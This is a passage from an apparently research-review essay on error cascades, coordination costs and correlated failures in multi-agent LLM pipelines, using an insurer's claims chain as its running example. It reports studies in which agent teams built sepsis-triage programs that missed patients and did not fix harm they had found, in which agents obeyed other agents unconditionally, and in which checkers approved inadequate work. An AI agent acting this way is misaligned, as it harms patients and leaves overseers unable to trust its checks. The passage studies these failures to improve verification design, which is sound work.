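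Detecting a problem may also do little good if later stages can't repair it. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) built a three-stage chain for consumer complaints about financial companies. The first stage made a decision, the second audited it, and the third was supposed to rescue difficult cases. Rahman ran 60 cases with full evidence and with compressed, incomplete or contradictory evidence. Among outputs in the required format, the audit flagged the damaged evidence every time, and the last stage never recovered from it.

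Outputs based on damaged evidence were no less likely to be in the required format and, if anything, slightly more likely. This qualifies Reid and colleagues' advice to use fixed fields at handoffs, since a form with every field filled in can still contain a false date. Rahman's success rates call for some caution, however, because a stage counted as successful only if its output included a positive judgement of validity. A model that correctly reported inadequate evidence may therefore have counted as a failure.

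### Repair by solving the problem again

Barrak (2025) measured repair directly in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. A planner, an executor and a critic all received the same multiple-choice question. The planner proposed an answer, the executor worked out its own in light of the plan, and the critic reviewed the result. Barrak used 673 programming, logic and school-examination questions and tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

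Barrak counted a repair when a model changed a wrong answer to the right one, and a harm when it did the reverse. Repairs outnumbered harms for every model in both later roles:

| Model | Executor: repairs | Executor: harms | Critic: repairs | Critic: harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

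Within these averages, the final error rate depended strongly on which models followed the first. As planner, GPT-4o got 11% of programming questions and 29% of logic questions wrong. When two more copies of GPT-4o followed it, the final error rates were the same. When Claude and then Gemini followed it, the final rates fell to 0.8% and 19%.

Gemini working alone also got 0.8% of the programming questions wrong, so it may have solved the problems again without detecting anything wrong in the earlier answers. A later model can repair errors this way only if it has the original question and can answer it. The checker in the claims chain has neither the invoice nor any other way to work out the correct amount, so replacing it with a stronger model would not help.

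Barrak concludes that most unrepaired failures start with the planner. The scoring rule makes this result likely, because it counts the planner as the source whenever the planner, executor and critic all give wrong answers. On a hard question, the executor and critic might have failed even with a blank plan. Changing only the planner's answer would show whether the plan misled them.

In Barrak's tables, simple chains of three GPT-4o models, with no structured record at each handoff, beat a single GPT-4o on all three sets of questions. Chains of Claude did at least as well as a single Claude, and only Gemini gained nothing from chaining. These results are less clear-cut than Barrak's warning, in the summary, that simple chains do worse than a competent single model. Adding structured handoffs raised the Claude chain's accuracy on programming questions from 61% to 98% but made almost no difference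 on logic questions.

### Strong models and bad instructions

A more capable model may also follow harmful instructions more faithfully. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the reliability of groups of agents by introducing 15 types of fault, some inside a single agent and others in the communication between agents. In one fault, named blind trust, an agent was told to accept another agent's instructions unconditionally. GPT-5 then had a robustness score of 6.3%, while the older and generally weaker DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn (2026) summarises the results in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*.

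Meiklejohn attributes the gap to GPT-5's stricter compliance with instructions. If so, the result shows how models respond to an instruction to trust, and a model that follows it closely might still be good at finding errors when asked to look for them. The same summary describes straight pipelines as extremely vulnerable, while groups that went back over their work kept 79–91% robustness.

Two other studies suggest that the design of a system can matter more than the strength of its models. One of them, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), covers 1,350 runs in which agents' tools sometimes failed. The larger of two models from the same family kept no more of its normal performance than the smaller one, and there were signs that the software's error handling mattered more than model size. The faults were mostly in tools, so the results are weaker evidence about false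 claims passed on at a handoff.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* compares three arrangements of agents, each including an agent altered to make mistakes. Performance dropped by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two. Letting agents challenge each other's outputs and adding an inspector to correct messages recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

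Errors do not always spread, even among agents that communicate freely. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) uses a test from computer science in which some members of a group may send arbitrary or contradictory messages. Groups of language models were more reliable than groups of traditional software agents in several network layouts. Giving more weight to messages from agents that appeared more credible improved their reliability further. In the contagion model, β would then differ for each link, depending on the sender.

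### Why the experiments disagree

The main studies differ in where the errors came from and in what the later models had to do:

| Experiment | Source of errors | Job of the later models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | A false notice in the first agent's instructions | Mostly to build on earlier work | 89–100% of agents adopted it |
| Singh and Pawar | Errors planted at the first stage | To turn earlier output into a new form | Detection became harder at each stage |
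| Rahman | Evidence damaged on purpose | To audit a decision, then rescue it | The audit flagged the damage, but no case recovered |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The models' own errors | To rewrite the same answer | Hallucination scores fell |
| Barrak | The models' own errors | To answer the same question again | Repairs outnumbered harms |

Planted and spontaneous errors can behave differently. Researchers plant errors because many communication faults are too rare or too dependent on timing to wait for, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains. A planted error may be more persuasive than a natural one, especially if the experimenter writes it into an agent's instructions. But natural errors tend to occur on difficult inputs, where the next model may fail too, as the chain of three GPT-4o models showed. It is therefore hard to predict which kind will spread further, and planting alone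 can't explain the pattern in the table.

Access to the truth explains more of the difference between the experiments' results. Models learn a great deal about photosynthesis and the Roman Empire in training, and a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a model in one of these experiments can correct an earlier answer without outside information. But no model can know the amount on a policyholder's invoice without the invoice. Similarly, agents can't tell that a notice about a data source is outdated unless they can look up the current source. The claims chain is therefore more like the experiments of Xie and colleagues and of Singh and Pawar than those in which answers improved.

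The wording of a model's task also matters. Jamshidi and colleagues asked each model to improve an answer, and Barrak's critic had to review one. An assessor, by contrast, has to decide whether a policy covers the damage, which it can do even when the amount is wrong. Telling it to question the amount would help only if it also had something to compare the amount with. In the groups that Xie and colleagues tested, for example, reviewers often failed to stop the false notice.

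This pattern fits Rappaport's account of distorted messages, which predicts that access to the original will reduce errors. The evidence is indirect, because the studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures of success. A direct test would plant the same wrong amounts in the same claims chain and vary only the assessor's documents and instructions. The tester could give the assessor the invoice without asking it to check the amounts, ask it to check them without giving it the invoice, and then do both. If D, the assessor's extra error rate with false summaries, falls only in the last case, the insurer needs to change both the documents and the instructions.

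## Experiments on adding more agents and more checks

An insurer that keeps paying wrong amounts may add another checker, much as a state in Tainter's theory adds officials to deal with each new problem. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims contain a wrong amount. Every checker has the invoice, catches 60% of the wrong claims that reach it and holds up 1% of the correct ones. The first checker catches 300 errors, the second 120 and the third 48. The third also holds up about 93 correct claims, so it may do more harm than good.

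Each added checker helps less than the last, even though these checkers make their mistakes independently, because each leaves fewer errors for the next to find. Almost any chain will therefore show diminishing returns. Tainter's theory also predicts that further complexity eventually lowers the total benefit, and that rising upkeep uses up the system's reserves. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares teams of agents with growing firms and counts maintenance among the burdens of growth. It also notes that when two designs differ by one agent, a tester need only consider what the extra agent changes.

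### Five ways to organise the same work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every design had the same prompts, tools and computing budget. The first version of the study, which Kim and Liu (2026) summarise in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, covered 180 combinations of model, design and task set. The current version covers 260, on six sets of tasks. Most teams had three working agents:

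- **Independent:** each agent works alone, and a final step combines their answers.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate in rounds until they settle on an answer.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the agents, who can also exchange messages with each other.

The table gives the success rates for two of the task sets. The number of turns (exchanges of reasoning and response) is each design's average across all tasks.

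| Design | Turns | Finance questions | Planning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 35% | 57% |
| Independent | 11.4 | about 55% | 17% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 61% | 33% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 63% | 28% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 60% | 35% |

The finance results resemble Tainter's curve. An independent team takes four more turns than a single agent and scores about 20 percentage points higher. A centralised team takes another 16 turns but gains only eight more points. A hybrid team takes 17 more turns than the centralised team and scores slightly lower.

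On the planning tasks, by contrast, every team did worse than the single agent, and the team with the fewest extra turns did worst. These tasks involve crafting objects in Minecraft, where each step changes the materials available for the next. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the third had anything useful to do. Finance questions are easier to divide, since one agent can study revenue while another studies costs.

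The results apply more directly to splitting up one model's job, such as the assessor's, than to the insurer's whole chain, because none of the four teams is a one-way chain. The insurer may gain from a team if several agents can examine the damage, the policy and the repair quotes separately, but it may lose if each calculation depends on the one before.

### The cost of coordination

Averaged over the tasks, the single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time. The three teams whose agents communicated scored between 45.2% and 47.7%, but took 3.6 to 6.2 times as many turns. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the growth in turns, where n is the number of agents:

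T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling a team from three agents to six raises the predicted number of turns from about 24 to 69. The curve used for this prediction summarises designs with at most four agents, so the figure for six is an extrapolation. Kim and colleagues conclude that under a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for reasoning.

Their own tests of larger teams show a less definite limit. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro improved little beyond five. Much larger teams can be worthwhile when the budget isn't tight. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) note in *Worse Together* that OpenAI used many agents working together to produce its result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

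Token use is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues matched the designs at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, yet they report five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent as for the hybrid team. With such similar success rates, equal token use would have given both almost the same number of successes per 1,000 tokens. The 4,800 average presumably leaves out the tokens that agents spent on coordination.

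*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a turning point at a similar team size. When teams built applications, the number of tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. Unlike Tainter's curve, which shows benefit, this one shows token use, and the team that uses the fewest tokens per agent does not necessarily build the best application.

### When one agent is already good enough

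Kim and colleagues also found that teams help less on tasks a single agent already does well. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%, and becomes negative above that. In software engineering and command-line work, this threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set.

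The threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and varying that coefficient alone across the interval moves the threshold from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. Office tasks are an exception, because the single agent succeeded 63% of the time and a decentralised team still did slightly better, at 66%.

The main statistical argument for the threshold is also flawed. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, citing a p-value of 0.004 after allowing for the small number of task sets. But that p-value is for the single agent's success rate term, which shows only that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for teams. The term for how this success rate changes the effect of extra agents has a p-value of 0.105. A later account, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*,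 treats the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design and does not claim it is universal.

### What an error amplification of 17.2 means

Kim and colleagues report an error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. This can't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, and 17 times that is far more than 100%. The study defines two measures:

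- **Task-level amplification** is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's. The average success rates give (1 − 0.370)/(1 − 0.466) = 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centralised teams.
- **Trace-level amplification** is an estimate of how far mistakes multiply during the work, based on the tokens in the agents' logs (traces). A single agent has a value of 1. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are on this scale.

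Kim and colleagues used one trace-level value per design for all six task sets, so the results from the six sets are not separate confirmations of the 17.2 figure. The figure also isn't evidence that mistakes cascade from agent to agent, because independent agents never see each other's work. Their mistakes can pass only to the final step, which combines the answers without checking them.

Factual error rates are easier to interpret. Independent teams had a rate 4.6% higher than the single agent's, while teams in which a coordinator or other agents checked the work had rates 22.7% lower on average. Checking therefore helped, but much less than one would infer from comparing 17.2 with 4.4.

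Extra links also created failures that a single agent cannot have, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what. The rate of these failures was 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams.

### Where team failures begin

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 logs into 14 types, which form three groups:

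| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | An agent disobeys the task specification |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | An agent ignores what another has told it |
| Verification | About 24% | A checker accepts inadequate work |

The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks, but they used older models, so those rates are little evidence of how current ones perform. The share of failures in each group also doesn't show how many came from using a team, since a single agent can disobey a specification too. Only the failures in the middle group clearly require more than one agent.

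Many of the systems already had a checker, but it often checked only superficially. Two redesigns by Cemri and colleagues improved success by 9.4% and 15.6%. A thorough checker might also catch failures that began in the other two groups, so the 24% share is not an upper limit on the failures that better checking could catch.

Two forecasting cases in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) show how extra stages can hurt forecasts. In one, a chain of agents produced a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In the other, agents criticised each other's forecasts, and pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view.

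### Nobody responsible for the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigates why teams can behave less safely than a single agent running the same model. In one task, either a single agent or a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers) built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

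No program could meet both the safety and cost targets, so each reflected a choice between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the sepsis cases cost an average of at least $1,445 per test patient.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The difference was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. Part of this loss was a trade-off for lower costs, which the instructions also asked for, but a missed case was fatal.

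Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for each member of a group leaving a duty to someone else. With Mythos Preview, for example, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm once they discovered it. In a regression across the models, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to four after accounting for these three behaviours.

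There are two reasons to be cautious about this explanation. The researchers gave another model the outcome of each run before using it to identify the behaviours in the logs, which may have influenced the results. The explanation also worked less well in a second task, where a news recommender had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. In that task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the five models.

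More reviewers did not reliably help. The team tried dedicated reviewers, reviews by fellow programmers and reviews by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat was unreliable too. The most effective remedy combined two changes:

1. The manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system.
2. One programmer became safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any file.

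Together, these brought the sepsis teams back into the single-agent range. On the recommender, Opus 4.6 was still eight points behind. The document alone hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts of the work.

In the claims chain, the equivalent of a safety lead would be a component that has access to both the invoice and the final payment and can stop the transfer. This would fill the task verification gap that Reid and colleagues describe. Another checker that compares the decision with the summary would add cost without closing that gap.

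### Agents that serve different users

The agents in these teams shared a goal, but agents with different owners may not. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures that arise only between agents with separate owners or private information, such as one agent never discovering that another could do the job.

Paliskara and colleagues gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a scarce resource. In one environment, for instance, researchers' agents drew on a single overnight computing budget that could not cover all their jobs. They compared this setup with a single coordinator serving every user. The budget and code-merging figures are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are shares of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

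| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth environment, personal assistants placed group orders and bookings. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

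Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. When four agents shared the computing budget, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents took some action, compared with 10% and 25% when 16 agents shared it. The larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, so size may not be the only cause.

Messaging had mixed effects. Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best result with the computing budget when they could send messages, and 7% when they couldn't. In the clinic, where agents could already read shared patient notes, teams did better without messages, scoring 81% against 70% on the runs that both kinds of team completed.

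The remedies also depended on the environment. A team lead told to rank jobs by value helped groups of four and eight users do better than the coordinator, but groups of 16 still fell short. For the personal assistants, letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. Their main problem seemed to be that they committed to an order before reading their messages. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 46% when they repeated the runs without this block.

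Clearer instructions in the clinic, including a rule against putting off urgent patients, raised the Opus 5 team's score from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, with the same number of agents. At least some of the apparent harm from complexity therefore came from poor rules. Tainter's curve does not separate the two effects.

### Whether newer models narrow the gap

Stronger models have not consistently closed the gap between teams and single agents. Mythos Preview, the most capable model that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, had the largest gap in the sepsis task but the smallest in the recommender task, at three points compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. All five were Claude models, so other model families may differ.

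Paliskara and colleagues' results are also mixed. Relative to their coordinators, teams of Opus 5 did better than teams of the smaller Sonnet 5 with the computing budget and the merge queue, but worse in the clinic.

For plain task performance, teams seem to help less when the single agent is stronger. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on web research. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. Three models on one set of tasks are too few to establish a trend, but the results fit the idea of a threshold.

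### Inefficiency or collapse

These experiments measure the benefits and drawbacks of each added layer, which Tainter could not do for Rome. They support part of his theory, since returns often diminish, as they did with stricter claim tracking, and sometimes become negative. But how returns change as layers are added depends on the task, and better rules can raise returns without removing any agents.

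The owner of a chain can also remove a check that does more harm than good, which a state can rarely do. The insurer, for example, can remove the third checker in a day. Unlike an official, a checker has no salary or office to protect, although a compliance department or a supplier might defend it. Where agents belong to different users, there may be nobody with the authority to replace them all with one coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems which arise on their own may lack even a team lead. Such systems resemble Tainter's states more closely than the insurer's chain does.

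Adding an agent that uses more time or money than its contribution is worth is ordinary inefficiency. A system collapses from complexity only if it first works at a stable level, then quickly loses most of its function for a long time, because added layers used up the time or money it once had for absorbing disturbances. Removing those layers beforehand should then prevent the loss.

None of these studies shows such a collapse. The largest losses, such as the 70% drop in planning success, come from comparisons between separately built systems in short runs. Paliskara and colleagues describe the teams without messages as collapsing, but those teams had no established level of performance to lose.

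A longer experiment could test for a collapse of this kind. Suppose the claims chain can process 100 claims an hour on a fixed budget, 60 arrive each hour, and a storm leaves a backlog of 200. The chain clears the backlog in 200/(100 − 60) = 5 hours. If extra checks reduce its capacity to 70 claims an hour, clearing the same backlog takes 20 hours, and at a capacity of 60 the backlog never clears. A tester could add one check at a time, repeat the surge at each stage, and then remove the newest checks to see whether the chain recovers.

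## Evidence that components fail together

The insurer's second and third checkers helped as much as they did only because the checkers made their mistakes independently. If all three tend to miss the same claims, the later ones catch far fewer of those the first one missed. This can happen even when no checker misleads another, because they may have learned from similar data or may all read the same faulty summary.

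### Three checkers with a common weakness

Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of errors, and an error gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of errors get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Reliability engineers account for shared causes with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from an event affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the idea to Fleming and notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 still uses it by default. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies it to AI reviewers. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors, and three tenths of those misses have a common cause, all three miss the same 3% of errors. Coincidence adds only about 0.04%, so the total is still about 3%, thirty times what it would be if their misses were independent.

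Extra checkers can't reduce that 3%. But two checkers can miss a similar share of errors together even when adding more checkers would keep reducing the share that all of them miss. Suppose 28.5% of errors are hard to spot, each checker independently misses 35% of those, and no checker misses the rest. Each checker again misses 10% of all errors, and any two miss 3.5% together, as with the common cause.

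| Checkers | Independent misses | Common cause | Hard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0% | 0.15% |

A tester who compared the checkers only in pairs could not tell the last two columns apart, even though a fifth checker is useless in one and valuable in the other. *Who Audits Whom* therefore uses pairwise correlation only to set an upper limit on the floor. To find the floor, the insurer has to count the errors that all the checkers miss.

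The program that combines the verdicts sets another minimum on the system's failure rate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that adding agents cannot help if this program fails.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, because two good models will agree on many right answers.

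| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

After controlling for accuracy, models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. According to the regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 5 points more often on HuggingFace and 13.5 points more often on Helm. If an insurer replaces two mediocre models with the best models from two rival companies, the new models' remaining mistakes may therefore coincide more often.

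A company's name is also a poor guide to a model's origins. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Accurate models may also agree more because they get the easy questions right and miss those with a tempting wrong option. This would explain the agreement without any shared training, but it would not make a second checker more useful, because the insurer still pays the wrong claim if both models misread a policy in the same way.

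Later work has found similar overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of model built to make decisions.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict how often models fail together. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. To estimate how much structure two models' answers shared, they measured how much better the answers compressed together than separately, after correcting for length and the mix of characters. Pairs whose answers differed more in structure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten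 sets of test questions, although the association was modest (average correlation −0.22). After accounting for structure, they found that differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors.

### What a panel of models is worth

When judges on a panel tend to make the same errors, the panel has fewer independent opinions than members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimates the number of effective votes as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when judging whether one sentence follows from another, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

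All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When the models agreed unanimously, they were wrong about 9% of the time. If an insurer sent claims to a human only when its checkers disagreed, a human would never review these unanimous errors.

Some of these may not be ordinary errors. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people chose, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so nine models that sided with a large human minority would all count as wrong. But grouping items by the level of human disagreement explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, and a finer grouping still left at least 66% unexplained on every dataset.

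Panels also struggled to beat their best member:

| Test | Judges | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first set of sentences | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second set of sentences | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the better explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

This comparison favours the single model because the researchers picked the best one after seeing the results. Qwen3-32B was best on Kohli's first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the first set, so an insurer would have done better with the panel than with a judge picked at random. An insurer with a good set of test claims can find its best model beforehand, and then gains less from adding the other eight.

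Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges on the same three kinds of task provided only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes by a comparable measure, so the additional 23 judges added almost no effective votes.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers encountered this problem before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides between their outputs. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 programmers at two universities. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

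Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They kept the original specification, for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and obtained 48 programs that passed an initial screening. They ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

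Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting that program.

No group of three failed more than 419 times, and 68% of the groups never failed. These figures are consistent with about 18 programs sharing a flaw that showed up on the same 419 inputs. A vote eliminated the flaw when at most one of the three programs had it and had no effect otherwise. The most common mistake was computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs made this mistake, including programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents.

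Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much voting improves reliability. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the solutions came from one model, that share fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

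### Why cutting links does not help

In a cascade, blocking a false claim at the handoff between models protects the later ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models that never saw each other's answers, so there was no handoff to block. Nogueira and colleagues' results with mixed groups show that diversity does help. Tieman and Markou also found that, under majority voting, groups of five models chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

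To avoid failing together, components have to differ in whatever causes the failure. Ecologists make the same point with the term response diversity, which describes species that do similar work but react differently to a disturbance. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs without this diversity that checked seven published counts from a satellite catalogue. The programs used different languages and data structures, and they agreed on all seven counts. Three counts were wrong, one by more than a factor of four, because both programs used the same mistaken definitions of the catalogue's status codes.

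The assessor and the checker in the claims chain have a similar weakness because both read the same summary, and they would still do so if the insurer moved the checker to a different provider. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three AI reviewers whose decision requires two votes. When their evidence was sound, the vote went wrong in 0.4% of unsafe cases. A fault in an observation they all relied on raised this to 99.6%. The size of the increase depends on the simulation's settings, which made each reviewer err more than nine times in ten when the observation was faulty. Three different models would not necessarily do better with the same bad evidence. The insurer would gain more by giving the assessor or the checker the invoice than by changing providers.

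The two patterns overlap when components share evidence. An error in the summary passes to both the assessor and the checker through ordinary handoffs, as in a cascade, but their agreement then looks like independent confirmation.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Firms that have no dealings with each other can make the same mistake if they use the same model. Economists and computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) formalised the idea. According to the summary in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), it showed that a shared scoring rule can be the best choice for each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less precise but independent judgements would. If one employer's model underrates an applicant, another employer may still judge them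 fairly, but not if every employer uses that model.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) measured how often separate systems with shared components reject the same people. Its results supported the idea that sharing components makes this more common. Kim, Garg and colleagues later tested this idea with language models that ranked real résumés for simulated employers, each of which interviewed its top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used different language models, about 20% got none. If all 20 had used one model for the same job, 75% would have got none.

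Some of those applicants were unsuited to the job, so the 20% isn't all error. The effects also changed when employers competed to hire. Employers did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest model from each company, even though the latest models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection. Applicants who found work got jobs they preferred when all the employers used one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

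*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) concludes that the usual objections to monoculture are weaker than they seem and warns against relying on the analogy with crops. It accepts that several different algorithms provide more information than one, provided that the single algorithm is no better than each of the others. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. Both papers are mainly about how fairly or efficiently a market distributes opportunities. An insurer worried that several checkers will miss the same overpayment has a different problem, for which the relevant point is the information lost by using one algorithm instead of several.

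### How concentrated supply is in 2026

Three suppliers dominate cloud computing. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26% of the world market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined 61% is slightly below the 63% that Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reported a year earlier.

Even these shares make hidden overlap likely. If the insurer's four model providers each picked one cloud company at random, in proportion to market share, the chance that at least two picked the same one would be about 57%. Providers don't actually choose at random, so the insurer has to ask them where their models run.

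Estimates for the models themselves depend on what the survey counts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, OpenAI received about 56% of spending on models in a survey of 100 executives at large companies. The executives expected OpenAI's share to be 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that ran the survey, is an investor in OpenAI. The split was more even in Marshall (2026), *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, where 33% of the 162 businesses that named a main platform for their agents chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic.

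Many companies already use more than one supplier. In the executives' survey, 78% used OpenAI's models in their operations and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. If one supplier has an outage, these companies may be able to switch to the other, but only if its model can handle the same tasks. Having two suppliers gives less protection against false content, because models from different companies make many of the same errors.

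Market shares are the closest evidence of Rappaport's hypercoherence, since they show that many firms depend on a few distant suppliers. Correlated errors aren't evidence of it, because changing one model doesn't change the others. However, market shares don't measure how much damage a supplier's failure would do, which depends on each firm's reserves and how long the failure lasts.

### When similar models are the better choice

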